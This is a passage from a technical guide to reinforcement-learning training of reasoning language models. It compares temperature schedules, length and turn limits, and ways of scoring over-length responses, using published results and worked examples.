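The scheduler hardly changed ordinary accuracy but raised pass@16 by two points. In the last row, the target fell by 10% over the final two-fifths of training, which improved accuracy a little but lost some of that variety. Falls of 15% and 20% made training unstable.

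The paper's headline gain is larger, 5.3 points of pass@1 on AIME 2024 for a seven-billion-parameter model, but that run also adapted the number of rollouts. Without that change, the gain was 2.3 points, and pass@16 was the same as with plain GRPO. The paper tested only one fixed temperature, T = 1, so a constant 0.8 or 1.2 might have done as well as varying it.

Raising the temperature on a schedule set in advance is simpler still. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, tried several such schedules on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a continuous linear rise, but adding 0.05 every 25 steps hurt accuracy. They suggest that with the smaller, more frequent increases, each one came before the model had made use of the last. But a linear rise is the extreme case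 of small, frequent increases, and it did fine, so chance variation between runs seems at least as likely an explanation.

### Starting each response hot and cooling it

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, vary the temperature within each response. Their method, *exploratory annealed decoding*, samples token number $t$ at

$$T_t = \max\{1 + T_{\max} - e^{t/d},\; T_{\min}\}$$

The temperature starts at $T_{\max}$, usually 1.2, and falls to a floor $T_{\min}$, which was 0.1 for their small models and 0.8 for a seven-billion-parameter one. The constant $d$ sets the speed of cooling. Responses tend to lengthen during training, so $d$ grows too, from 25 by 5 per training step. The formula gives these lengths for the small models:

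| Training step | d | Tokens sampled above T = 1 | Tokens before T reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 | 19 |
| 100 | 525 | 96 | 390 |
| 400 | 2,025 | 370 | 1,503 |

The method also holds the temperature at 1 for the first few tokens, which are often stock phrases. Responses could be up to 3,072 tokens long, so in the early steps the method samples almost all of a long response at 0.1. Annealed decoding uses a low temperature for far more tokens than a high one, and a fixed temperature of 0.6 is higher than the temperature it uses for most tokens.

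The case for this schedule is that early tokens decide the approach and later ones fill in the details. Yang and colleagues measured average entropy by position in a Llama model's answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and found that it declined. They also branched a reasoning model's responses at different points, took a majority vote over the answers, and found that early branches gave better accuracy than late ones. Their theoretical argument, that the data processing inequality makes expected entropy fall with position, is weaker. This isn't true of text in general, since a response can open with a fixed phrase and then reach a real choice.

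The first token of a solution can also be too predictable for a higher temperature to help much. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) measured this with a seven-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. The model's top choice for the first token had an average probability of 65%, and its twentieth choice had about one in 77,000. When forced to begin with the twentieth choice, the model still solved 85.4% of problems, against 87.7% with the first. Even at T = 2, a group of eight solutions would include one that begins with the twentieth choice only 1.4% of the time. Kim and No therefore sample the first token uniformly from the top 20 and leave the temperature unchanged. On a three-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 84.5% to 86.3%, compared with 85.6% for sampling the first token at T = 2.

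Yang and colleagues compared annealed decoding with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on mathematics, using models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. In their training curves, annealing gave higher pass@16 than any fixed temperature, though the advantage shrank with 16 rollouts per prompt. Gains in reliability, scored by the worst of 16 responses, lasted only when the learner reweighted responses to correct for the difference between the annealed sampler and the policy at T = 1.

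An outside comparison is less favourable to annealing. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, trained two sizes of Qwen3 base model on mathematics. At both sizes, average accuracy with annealed decoding was within 0.1 points of that with a fixed temperature of 1.2.

### Several temperatures in one group

A team unsure which temperature to use can sample responses to each prompt at several. Zhuang and colleagues did this with temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4 while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. They had already run a dense sweep of single temperatures, so the baseline was unusually well tuned. The mixture matched the fastest single temperature and passed it at step 95. The method also worked when most of the temperatures were much higher. With one temperature at 1.0 and the other four between 1.8 and 2.1, accuracy was about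 56%, the same as with the best single temperature. With the other four around 3, it still reached 51%.

By contrast, *MDP-GRPO* (2026) mixes temperatures within a group, using values such as 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. It trains models to follow instructions with several constraints, and the mix is meant to make uninformative groups rarer.

Mixing temperatures complicates the update because no single distribution produced the whole group. The learner can divide each response's logits by the temperature used to sample it, which trains the same weights to do well at several temperatures. If the learner uses one temperature for every response, most of the group has sampler mismatch, which introduces a systematic error.

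Suppose half of a group is sampled at T = 0.6 and half at T = 1.4, but the learner computes token probabilities at T = 1. The colder responses are correct more often, so their advantages average +0.1 and those of the hotter responses average −0.1. In the four-token example, the colder half oversamples "So" with positive advantages and the hotter half undersamples it with negative ones, so both halves raise the logit of "So". Both also lower the logit of "Wait". The model therefore becomes more deterministic even if neither word affected the answers. If the learner instead uses the temperature at which each response was sampled, these effects cancel on average.

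This kind of mismatch can make training collapse. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), a four-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with uncorrected GRPO collapsed when the rollouts were sampled at either T = 0.6 or T = 1.2. Zhuang and colleagues tested whether the learner should reuse the sampling temperatures when these vary by token, and found that training was better and steadier when it did. *MDP-GRPO* follows its mixed sampling with a standard GRPO update, which avoids this mismatch only if the code divides each response's logits by the temperature used to sample that response.

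*TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by training on responses from only one of its two temperatures. Each group has one cold response, sampled at 0.3, and three hot ones, sampled at 1.2. All four rewards count toward the group's mean and standard deviation, but the model is updated only on the hot responses, with their probabilities computed at 1.2. If one hot response is right and two are wrong, their advantages before dividing by the standard deviation are +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 when the cold response is right, and +0.75, −0.25 and −0.25 when the cold response is wrong. Lin and colleagues describe this difference as a signal of how much exploration helped on that prompt.

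That description is probably too strong. The cold response's reward shifts the advantages of all three hot responses equally, whatever tokens they contain, and this shift roughly cancels over many samples when the sampler and learner match. It can make updates less noisy, but the model can't learn much from it about which exploratory steps were good. The method also gives extra weight to tokens whose probabilities differ most between temperatures 0.3 and 1.2, and this weighting may matter more.

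Lin and colleagues report average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen3 models:

| Training method | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO at T = 0.3 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| GRPO at T = 1.2 | 67.0 | 66.2 |
| Mixed group, equal token weights | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| Mixed group, extra weight on temperature-sensitive tokens | 69.4 | 70.2 |

The gain over GRPO at a temperature of 1.2 is 2.4 points for the smaller model and 4.0 for the larger. But the comparison includes no fixed temperature between 0.3 and 1.2, where several teams found their best results.

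A related design sets the temperature by the type of token. Zhuang and colleagues keep a running record of recent entropies and use a higher temperature wherever the current position's entropy ranks near the top, for example in the highest 40%. They call the tokens at these positions reasoning tokens, and those where the model is confident knowledge tokens. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 26.7% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 23.1% and 24.6% for fixed temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. But its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 40.5%, compared with 44.4% before training and 51.7% and 53.3% with the fixed temperatures. They attribute the drop to the model spreading its probability over more solution paths. That seems backwards, since a wider spread should raise pass@256, and the results fit a narrower policy better.

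On a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, the same token rule worked well for 100 steps, but then test accuracy fell sharply while training reward stayed normal. Applying the higher temperature to only half of the tokens fixed this.

Kim and No tried both designs on grade-school mathematics with a three-billion-parameter model and a single GRPO baseline. Mixed groups raised pass@1 from 84.5% to 85.1%, and token-based temperatures raised it to 85.7%. On a test of 1,319 problems, these are gains of 7 and 15 problems. Both designs scored slightly below the baseline on pass@64.

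### Learning the temperature from reward

Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, let the rewards choose. Their method, TAMPO, picks one temperature per training step from ten candidates between 0.6 and 1.5, so each group still has a single temperature and the learner uses the same one. It then works out which candidates to favour without sampling anything more:

1. For each response, compute how probable it would have been at every candidate temperature. A response made of likely tokens is most probable at a low temperature, and one with several surprising tokens at a higher one.
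2. Turn those probabilities into weights that sum to 1, and multiply them by the response's advantage.
3. Average the results over the batch and blend them into a running score for each candidate.
4. Draw the next step's temperature from the candidates with the best scores.

If responses with surprising tokens tend to be right, the temperature rises. Dang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model on mathematics for 200 steps and tested every version at T = 1, averaging over five benchmarks:

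| Training temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.9 | 42.0 | 60.8 |
| Fixed 1.2 | 41.6 | 61.1 |
| Fixed 1.5 | 42.6 | 62.1 |
| Linear rise from 0.9 to 1.5 | 42.8 | 59.7 |
| TAMPO | 44.5 | 63.8 |

The fixed baselines are reasonable, but TAMPO also has settings to tune. Dang and colleagues tried five other combinations of two of them: how fast the running score changes and how many candidates remain available. Those five averaged 42.3 on the same benchmarks, with a low of 40.9. An untuned TAMPO was therefore no better than an untuned fixed temperature, and the published gain is the difference between the best of six TAMPO versions and the best of three fixed temperatures.

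Zhou and colleagues propose a method that sets the temperature token by token. A small added network takes the model's internal state as input and either keeps the current temperature or draws a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. The same advantages train both the network and the language model, in alternating updates, and the learner reuses the temperature recorded for each token. During training, the network learned to set higher temperatures for harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculation.

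Their comparison covers most of the designs in one setup. Accuracy is an average over six mathematics benchmarks, and pass@8 over three:

| Training temperature | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B pass@8 | 4B accuracy | 4B pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.6 | 27.7 | 57.7 | 37.6 | 68.0 |
| Fixed 1.0 | 28.9 | 56.1 | 38.5 | 68.4 |
| Fixed 1.2 | 29.4 | 59.6 | 39.6 | 68.2 |
| Annealed from 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.4 | 59.7 | 39.7 | 68.8 |
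| TAMPO | 28.3 | 59.4 | 38.8 | 69.2 |
| Learned for each token | 30.5 | 61.8 | 40.9 | 73.5 |

The learned temperature beats a fixed 1.2 by a little over one point of accuracy and by two to five points of pass@8. That margin is uncertain for two reasons. The best fixed temperature for accuracy, 1.2, was also the highest tested, so 1.3 or 1.4 might have closed some of the gap. Each model also answered the test questions with its own temperature strategy, so the scores combine the effects of training and test-time sampling.

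Simpler versions were less reliable. A network that chose one temperature per prompt did worse than a fixed temperature of 1.2 on the smaller model, and one that changed the temperature at every token did worse on the larger model.

### When a schedule is worth its complexity

Published temperature schedules differ in shape. When entropy was held steady, the temperature rose through training. TAMPO's temperature settled near 1.3 and then drifted down. Zhou and colleagues' network raised the temperature, lowered it, and raised it again. A team that copies one of these schedules has little reason to expect the same benefit in its own run.

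Most of the gains from varying the temperature are one or two points over a sensible fixed value, about what a team could lose by choosing the fixed value badly. A team should therefore try two or three fixed values first. If the budget allows only one run, sampling each group's responses at a mix of temperatures across the plausible range reduces the risk of a bad choice with little overhead, provided that the learner divides each response's logits by the temperature used to sample it.

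An entropy-holding rule makes most sense in a long run where entropy keeps falling and pass@k matters. Its only input is entropy, which the trainer already logs. Suppose the team from the earlier example started at T = 1.0 with an entropy of 0.31 nats, and entropy has dropped to 0.25. The rule would raise the temperature to 1.015 and check again after the next step. The team should cap the temperature at a value where accuracy is still good, because the rule doesn't measure accuracy and would keep raising the temperature even if the model's answers were getting worse.

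When the temperature changes from token to token, the software has to record each value and pass it to the learner. Zhou and colleagues' version took 13% longer to train. Per-token temperatures are worth trying when a tuned fixed temperature has stopped producing new correct solutions to hard problems. A fair test compares them with that tuned temperature over several seeds.

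## Setting the length limit

When a rollout reaches the length limit, the software stops generating. The checker then usually finds no final answer and gives the response the same reward as a wrong one. A team may choose a limit only to save time and memory, but the limit also changes what the model learns.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, write the limit as part of the reward. With $r$ the ordinary reward, $L$ the length of the response, $L_{\max}$ the limit and $\rho$ the reward for a wrong answer,

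$$r' = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } L \le L_{\max} \\ \rho & \text{if } L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer finished within the limit and 0 otherwise, an approach's average reward is the probability that it is correct and finishes in time. Suppose a model can solve a problem in two ways. A direct calculation is correct 50% of the time and always finishes within 8,000 tokens. A slower approach that checks each step would be correct 80% of the time without a limit, but only half of its attempts finish within 8,000 tokens, and correct attempts are no more likely to finish than incorrect ones. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, the average reward is 0.4 for the slower approach and 0.5 for the direct one, so training favours the less accurate method. At a limit of 16,000 tokens, if 95% of the slower attempts finish, their average reward is 0.76 and training favours the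 slower approach.

Because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, training against an over-length response lowers the probability of a useful "Wait" near the start as well as the padding near the end. A response gains nothing by being far below the limit, but lengths vary between attempts, so an approach that averages just under the limit will often exceed it. Models therefore tend to settle well below the limit.

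### What a tight limit costs

Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, which can normally write up to 32,768 tokens, under three much shorter limits. They tested it on four mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and the much easier MATH-500.

| Training limit | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average tokens | Tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
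| Before training | 56.9 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 10,177 | 15,956 |
| 8,192 | 55.3 | 24.8 | 81.8 | 2,915 | 4,465 |
| 6,144 | 52.3 | 20.2 | 80.9 | 2,009 | 2,821 |
| 4,096 | 49.4 | 19.2 | 77.7 | 1,646 | 2,481 |

The 8,192-token limit shortened responses by 71% and lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points, but accuracy on AIME fell by 4.1 points. Over 75% of the original model's AIME responses exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% of its MATH-500 responses. During training, more than 45% of rollouts hit the limit at first, and over 10% still did after 200 steps. The limit therefore reduced reward mainly on problems that need long solutions.

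This experiment has no run with a long limit for comparison, so some of the loss could come from other parts of the training setup. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Anti-Length Shift*. They trained three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with the same method at limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, then tested them all with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Model | AIME 2024, 4K limit | AIME 2024, 8K limit | MATH-500, 4K limit | MATH-500, 8K limit |
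|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 43.1 | 52.2 | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| 7B | 54.8 | 62.6 | 93.4 | 94.3 |
| 32B | 65.3 | 73.2 | 94.5 | 95.0 |

Scores under the tighter limit were eight or nine points lower on AIME and less than one point lower on MATH-500 than under the looser limit. The 32-billion-parameter model had scored 72.4 on AIME before training, so the 4K run made it worse at hard problems. Its MATH-500 score rose slightly, so that easier benchmark alone would not have shown the decline.

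### Keeping the cutoff and changing the update

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that much of this loss comes from how GRPO handles over-length responses. They keep a hard cutoff at 4,000 tokens, with zero reward for longer responses, and change three other parts of training.

The first change is to divide advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's own. Under a tight length limit, many groups contain only one or two successes, and dividing by the group's standard deviation greatly magnifies their advantages. *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports advantages as high as 3.75 in groups of 16, the value a single success produces. Using the batch's standard deviation halved that maximum. In DLER's experiments, the same change raised AIME accuracy by about three points over standard GRPO at a similar response length.

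Like DAPO, DLER also raises the upper bound in GRPO's clipping rule. The original rule affected only about 1% of tokens, but these included many of the words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". With the higher bound, those words could gain more probability when they led to success. Entropy fell at first but then recovered, whereas it had collapsed under the original bound.

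The third change is to filter prompts. At the start, nearly half of the prompts had no rewarded response among their 16 rollouts, mostly because every rollout ran past the limit. Later, almost 40% had 16 correct responses. Neither kind of prompt is informative, so DLER discards both and samples more until the batch is full. Filtering probably helps because the replacements are problems that the model can only sometimes finish within the limit. Without filtering, responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With it, they shortened quickly and then grew again as the model took on harder problems.

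DLER's own tests show a full recovery of accuracy. Wu and colleagues later tested the released models again, with less favourable results for the larger one:

| | 1.5B before | 1.5B DLER | 7B before | 7B DLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, DLER's test | 29.8 | 34.4 | 55.4 | 55.6 |
| AIME 2024, retest | 30.0 | 35.8 | 55.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025, retest | 23.5 | 25.6 | 39.9 | 33.6 |
| Average tokens, five benchmarks, DLER's test | 10,499 | 2,466 | 7,747 | 2,405 |

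The two tests used slightly different sampling settings, which may explain some of the gap. But Liu, Dong and colleagues also saw a loss when they applied part of the method, with a 6,000-token limit, to a stronger eight-billion-parameter model. Its AIME score fell from 66.4 to 63.5 as its responses shrank to less than half their original length. They attribute the loss to the public training problems, which may be too easy for such a model, and recovered it by merging some of the weight changes back into the original model. Better optimization makes a hard cutoff less harmful, but a 4,000-token limit probably still hurts stronger models on the hardest problems.

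Some teams may accept that drawback for the speed. The 1.5-billion-parameter DLER model wrote 128 responses to an AIME problem in 52 seconds, while the original model took 59 seconds to write one.

### Raising the limit in stages

A team can also start with a short limit and lengthen it later. DeepScaleR, an open project led by Luo, Tan and colleagues, did this with the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model. The limit was about 8,000 tokens at first, 16,000 from step 1,040 and 24,000 from step 1,520. The developers' model card, *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, gives AIME scores of 33%, 38% and 43% for the three stages, up from 28.8% before training.

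The whole run took 3,800 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 for repeating DeepSeek-R1's training with a limit of 32,000 tokens or more. That estimate was based on about 8,000 steps, so the short early limit explains only part of the difference.

NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, the model from the earlier temperature comparison, went through similar stages. Liu, Yang and colleagues also matched the problems to the limit:

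| Limit | Training problems | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | fairly easy; DeepSeek-R1 mostly needs 2,000 to 4,000 tokens | to reach an answer with less repetition; accuracy dips, then recovers |
| 16K | a larger share of hard ones | to use the extra room; responses lengthen and accuracy rises a lot |
| 24K | about 2,500 hard ones | to solve harder problems, with another large gain |
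| 32K | hard ones again | little more, for a model that is already strong |

Training with an 8K limit before moving to 16K gave a better result than starting at 16K, even though the model's score fell during the 8K stage. About 30% of responses exceeded the 8K limit at first, and average length fell from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000 by step 600. After 1,200 steps, the AIME 2025 score had dropped from 48.4 to 44.6. It then rose to 56.7 in the 16K stage, while a model that went straight to 16K levelled off at 51.8. Liu, Yang and colleagues think the starting model had copied DeepSeek-R1's long solutions without being able to use them well, and that the short limit forced it to learn a more compact style.

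The comparison is better evidence for the 8K stage as a whole than for its length limit, because the model that skipped the stage also missed at least 1,200 steps of training on easier problems, and no run used those problems with a 16K limit. Extending the 8K stage didn't help much. After 1,200, 1,600 and 2,300 steps at 8K, the 16K stage ended at 56.7, 56.7 and 54.8 on AIME 2025. A team can therefore move to 16K before accuracy has fully recovered.

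Whether a limit is short depends on the model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) began with a limit of 24K tokens, which left 30–50% of responses unfinished at first and about 15% after 100 steps. This stage brought different starting models to a similar average length of around 16K tokens. A 32K stage then stabilized the length, and a 40K stage encouraged longer reasoning, because the models were not using all of the 64K tokens available in tests.

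The share of responses cut off at the limit isn't enough to decide when to raise it. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), which trained a mathematics model that can run code, kept an 8K limit even though many responses hit it, because the model was still learning to reason more efficiently. The developers raised the limit to 12K only once the 8K limit was holding back further progress.

Raising the limit in stages isn't always necessary. *TACLer* (2026) kept the limit at 8K throughout and changed the problem difficulty between stages. Wu and colleagues also held the limit at 8K, using DeepScaleR's starting model and training problems, and reached 52.2% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepScaleR's 40.3%. The two runs differed in many other settings, including the number of rollouts per prompt, but the result shows that a model can learn to solve hard problems without training at 24K.

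A short limit is most harmful when the model almost never solves the problems. *MedPsy* (2026) trained small medical models first on easy and moderate questions and then on hard ones, penalizing responses that came close to the limit. A comparison run used only hard questions, which the starting model had never solved. Correctness gave the model almost nothing to learn from, but the length penalty still applied, so responses became shorter while accuracy fell. On the hardest benchmark, the four-billion-parameter model from this run scored 4.3 points lower than the one trained in two stages.

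### Limits that depend on the problem

A single limit is often too loose for easy problems and too tight for hard ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues ran another 150 steps of DLER training with a limit of 2,000 tokens for problems the model usually solved and 4,000 for the rest. The seven-billion-parameter model's average response shortened from 2,405 to 2,167 tokens, but its AIME score fell from 55.6 to 53.9.

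TRiMS sets the cutoff for each group of responses at 2,048 tokens if any of them reaches the correct answer in fewer tokens than that, and at 4,096 otherwise. Bian and colleagues report that this shortened responses by more than 80%. AIME accuracy rose from 29.2% to 29.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and fell from 51.7% to 49.6% for a seven-billion-parameter one. A weakness of the rule is that one lucky guess in 500 tokens causes a careful 3,000-token solution in the same group to be counted as a failure.

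*Dynamic outlier truncation*, the method in *Anti-Length Shift*, is more cautious. Wu and colleagues noticed that responses grew longer during training even on problems that the model always solved, where every advantage is zero. They attribute this to the model using the same weights for all problems. Training on hard problems makes words such as "wait" and "however" more likely on easy ones too, where they lead to unnecessary checks.

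The method therefore shortens responses only in groups where every answer is correct:

1. Let all the responses finish, up to the ordinary limit.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their lengths.
3. Cut any response that exceeds $\mu + 3\sigma$ by at least 32 tokens.
4. Grade the shortened response again, which usually turns it into a failure.

Suppose a group has 32 correct responses, 31 of them 1,000 tokens long and one 4,000. Because all are correct, every advantage is zero before any response is cut off. The mean length is 1,094 tokens and the standard deviation is 522, so a cutoff three standard deviations above the mean falls at 2,659. The long response is then cut off before it reaches its answer and is marked wrong, which gives it an advantage of −5.6 and each of the others +0.18.

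The outlier rule affected fewer than 0.5% of responses, yet it reduced the model's token use on AIME by a quarter. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.2% using 5,151 tokens, compared with 51.5% and 6,879 tokens when Wu and colleagues left out the rule. Most of the gain over the starting model's 30.0% came from the rest of the training. Applying the rule to groups with wrong answers as well lowered the score to 47.8%, and cutoffs of one or two standard deviations made training collapse.

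The three-sigma rule also needs at least 11 responses per prompt, because no response in a group of $G$ can be more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations above the mean. For a group of eight, that maximum is 2.6. Wu and colleagues used 32 responses per prompt.

### When long responses earn more

Rewarding longer responses can also make them hit the limit. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, reproduced an earlier method that adds $L/L_{\max}$ to the reward for correctness. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, 52.9% of responses were hitting it by step 54. Accuracy suffered badly because many solutions were cut off before the answer.

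When the reward includes a bonus for length, a response that uses half of the limit earns 1.5 if it is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. One that runs to the limit without finishing earns 1.0 from length alone. If the model would be right less than half the time, never finishing earns more on average than answering at the halfway point. Padding also raises the reward for a correct response, until the limit cuts off its answer.

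Xin and colleagues instead used a length reward that rises to a peak at half the limit and then falls. Moving the peak to 40%, 60% or 80% of the limit changed average accuracy by less than two points. When the peak was at the limit, responses again grew until they hit it. Responses kept shrinking when the peak was at 10%, and accuracy jumped early and then declined.

### Limits for agents

An agent's rollout is a whole episode, so it can end at a limit on turns, on calls to a particular tool, or on total context. A turn is one action by the model and the environment's reply. The context includes text the model didn't write, so a search agent may fail because one web page filled its context, even if every decision it made was sensible. The training log should therefore record which limit ended each episode.

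A turn limit, like a token limit, favors some strategies over others. If a question takes four turns to answer and two more to verify, a five-turn limit rewards answering without verifying. With a much higher limit, the agent has more chances to take unnecessary actions, and the single reward at the end is spread over more actions.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, compared turn limits for an agent answering questions that require a search engine. With a limit of ten turns, the agent improved faster at first, but its performance soon collapsed. With five, training was stable, but performance levelled off. The best run started with a low limit and raised it in steps. They suggest that an agent needs to master simple tasks before it can use extra turns well.

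They also tested the growing limit in other environments, with seven-billion-parameter models:

| Environment | Standard training | Growing turn limit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered by search | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| Tasks on realistic websites | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| Text-based crafting game | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| Instructions in a grid world | 92.2 | 96.7 |

The growing limit did better in all four comparisons, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. Judging by the scores, the test sets had about 400, 50, 100 and 90 tasks, so the gains on websites and in the game were two tasks each. The search result is the most convincing, with a gain of about 17 questions.

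More turns don't always cause a collapse. *ZipRL* (2026) trained a search agent that compresses its context as it works, compared limits of 5, 20 and 30 turns, and found that 20 worked best. Compression may have helped, since it keeps old search results from filling the context, but the comparison doesn't test that.

Agents trained on long episodes may mainly learn how to use many turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave trained and untrained agents eight attempts per task and varied the turn limit. The trained agents were clearly better when allowed many turns, but their advantage shrank at low limits, and on some tasks the untrained agents did better. The low limits had not simply made the tasks impossible, since both kinds of agent still scored well below the best score achievable in so few turns. The paper conjectures that training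 had improved long-range behaviour more than individual actions. A team that plans to deploy an agent with a low turn limit should therefore test it at that limit.

For some tasks, the training data suggests a limit. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) trained an agent to collect passages from long documents. None of its training questions needed more than six passages, so the agent could hold up to six at a time. It could add a passage up to seven times and drop one up to three times, which left a little room for mistakes but prevented endless adding and dropping. The prompt stated these limits, and the software ignored any action beyond them without ending the episode. Stating a limit matters because, without information about how many actions remain, an agent can't learn when to stop searching and answer.

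### Choosing a limit from measured lengths

Suppose a team wants to train a reasoning model on mathematics. It samples 16 responses to each of 200 problems with a 32K limit and sorts the problems by accuracy. For each shorter limit, it counts the responses that were correct and would have finished in time. These figures are invented:

| Problems | Share of the set | Correct at 32K | Correct within 16K | Correct within 8K | Correct within 4K |
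|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 90% | 90% | 89% | 81% |
| Medium | 35% | 50% | 49% | 38% | 15% |
| Hard | 25% | 15% | 11% | 3% | 0.3% |

An 8K limit would lower the success rate across the whole set from 57% to 50%, but reward on the hard problems would fall by 80%. The chance that a group of eight responses to a hard problem contains at least one rewarded response would fall from 73% to 22%. That chance would be 61% with a 16K limit and 2% with a 4K limit.

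On easy problems, a 4K limit would add failures only by cutting off solutions that would otherwise have been correct, and the model would learn from those failures only to be brief. The share of groups with both rewarded and unrewarded responses would rise from 57% to 81%, which would make these problems seem more informative.

If the team can run only one stage, it should choose 16K. If it can run two, it can leave out the hard problems and start at 8K to make the responses more compact, then bring those problems back at 16K. It should measure response lengths again before the second stage, because the first will have changed them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues automate a similar calculation in their LASER-D method, which gives a bonus to correct responses below a target length. About every 20 steps, the method estimates how many correct responses would fit within each possible length and sets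 separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems.

During the 8K stage, the share of over-length responses should fall within the first few hundred steps. If it doesn't, the limit is too tight or the problems are too hard. The team should also test the model on held-out hard problems at 32K, because the share may fall only because the model has stopped using approaches that need longer responses. An early drop in accuracy on this test is normal, as AceReason showed, but if accuracy is still falling once response length has levelled off, the team should raise the limit.

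## Scoring responses that hit the limit

Even a sensible length limit leaves some responses unfinished, and the team has to decide how to handle them in the update. The share of unfinished responses varies widely. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) chose a 16K limit so that fewer than 10% of rollouts would exceed it at the start of training. He and colleagues at Skywork started training with an 8K limit, which about 40% of responses exceeded.

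Most teams use one of these rules:

- Count an over-length response as a failure, with the same reward as a wrong answer.
- Leave it out of the update, so that its tokens get no advantage. This is *masking*, also known as overlong filtering.
- Subtract a penalty that grows as a response approaches the limit.

Whichever rule applies, the grader first has to detect unfinished responses. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of popular training techniques, shows that weaker models sometimes give the right answer and then keep writing aimlessly until they hit the limit. A grader that checks only the answer gives such a response full reward, so training reinforces the failure to stop. Checking for the end marker as well avoids this.

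### One group of eight under each rule

Suppose a group contains three correct responses, three that finish with a wrong answer, and two that hit the limit. Correct responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Masking skips the unfinished responses in the update, but they can either count as zeros in the group's mean or be left out of it.

| Treatment of the two over-length responses | Group mean | Each correct response | Each wrong response | Each over-length response | Sum |
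|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Mask, but keep in the baseline | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | none | +0.75 |
| Drop before computing the baseline | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | none | 0 |

Counting responses that hit the limit as failures teaches the model to finish as well as to be right. It also gives a solution cut off one line before the right answer the same score as a wrong one. If both unfinished responses would have been correct with more room, a longer limit would have given each an advantage of +0.375 instead of −0.375. Some teams still want this pressure to finish within a limit. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* gives zero reward above a length threshold, which combines correctness and brevity in one criterion with no length coefficient to tune.

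Masking the two responses but keeping them in the baseline removes the direct push against them. The six finished responses still gain because the two zeros lower the mean. Wang and colleagues show that each finished response's advantage rises by the masked share of the group times the average reward of the finished responses. Here that is 2/8 × 0.5 = 0.125, which gives the sum of +0.75 across the six responses. The model therefore still learns to finish, but more weakly. If the run also uses top-p sampling and the learner does not correct for it, a positive sum like this can also lower the policy's entropy.

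Dropping the two unfinished responses before computing the baseline means that only finished answers are compared. The model learns to give right answers rather than wrong ones, but the reward doesn't encourage it to finish. When an attempt is going badly, hitting the limit even scores better than finishing, since a wrong answer gets −0.5 and an unfinished one gets nothing.

In a toy model, the policy makes a single choice between a correct, a wrong and an unfinished response, with the group's proportions as its probabilities. One update with the earlier formula, using a step size of 1 and averaging over the eight responses, lowers the unfinished share from 25% to 22.2% if unfinished responses count as failures, to 24.0% if they are masked but stay in the baseline, and to 24.7% if they are dropped.

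On a harder prompt with one correct, five wrong and two unfinished responses, dropping the unfinished ones raises the unfinished share to 26.3%. The update moves probability away from the many wrong answers, and some of it goes to responses that never finish. Counting unfinished responses as failures keeps the share at 25.2%.

The rules also differ in which groups the model can learn from. If six responses are correct and the other two hit the limit, dropping those two leaves six identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from the group. Counting them as failures gives each of them an advantage of −0.75 and each correct response +0.25, so the group trains the model only to be brief.

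Masking also wastes computation, because the skipped responses are the longest. If the two unfinished responses have 8,000 tokens each and the other six average 4,000, masking discards 40% of the group's tokens.

### A penalty that grows near the limit

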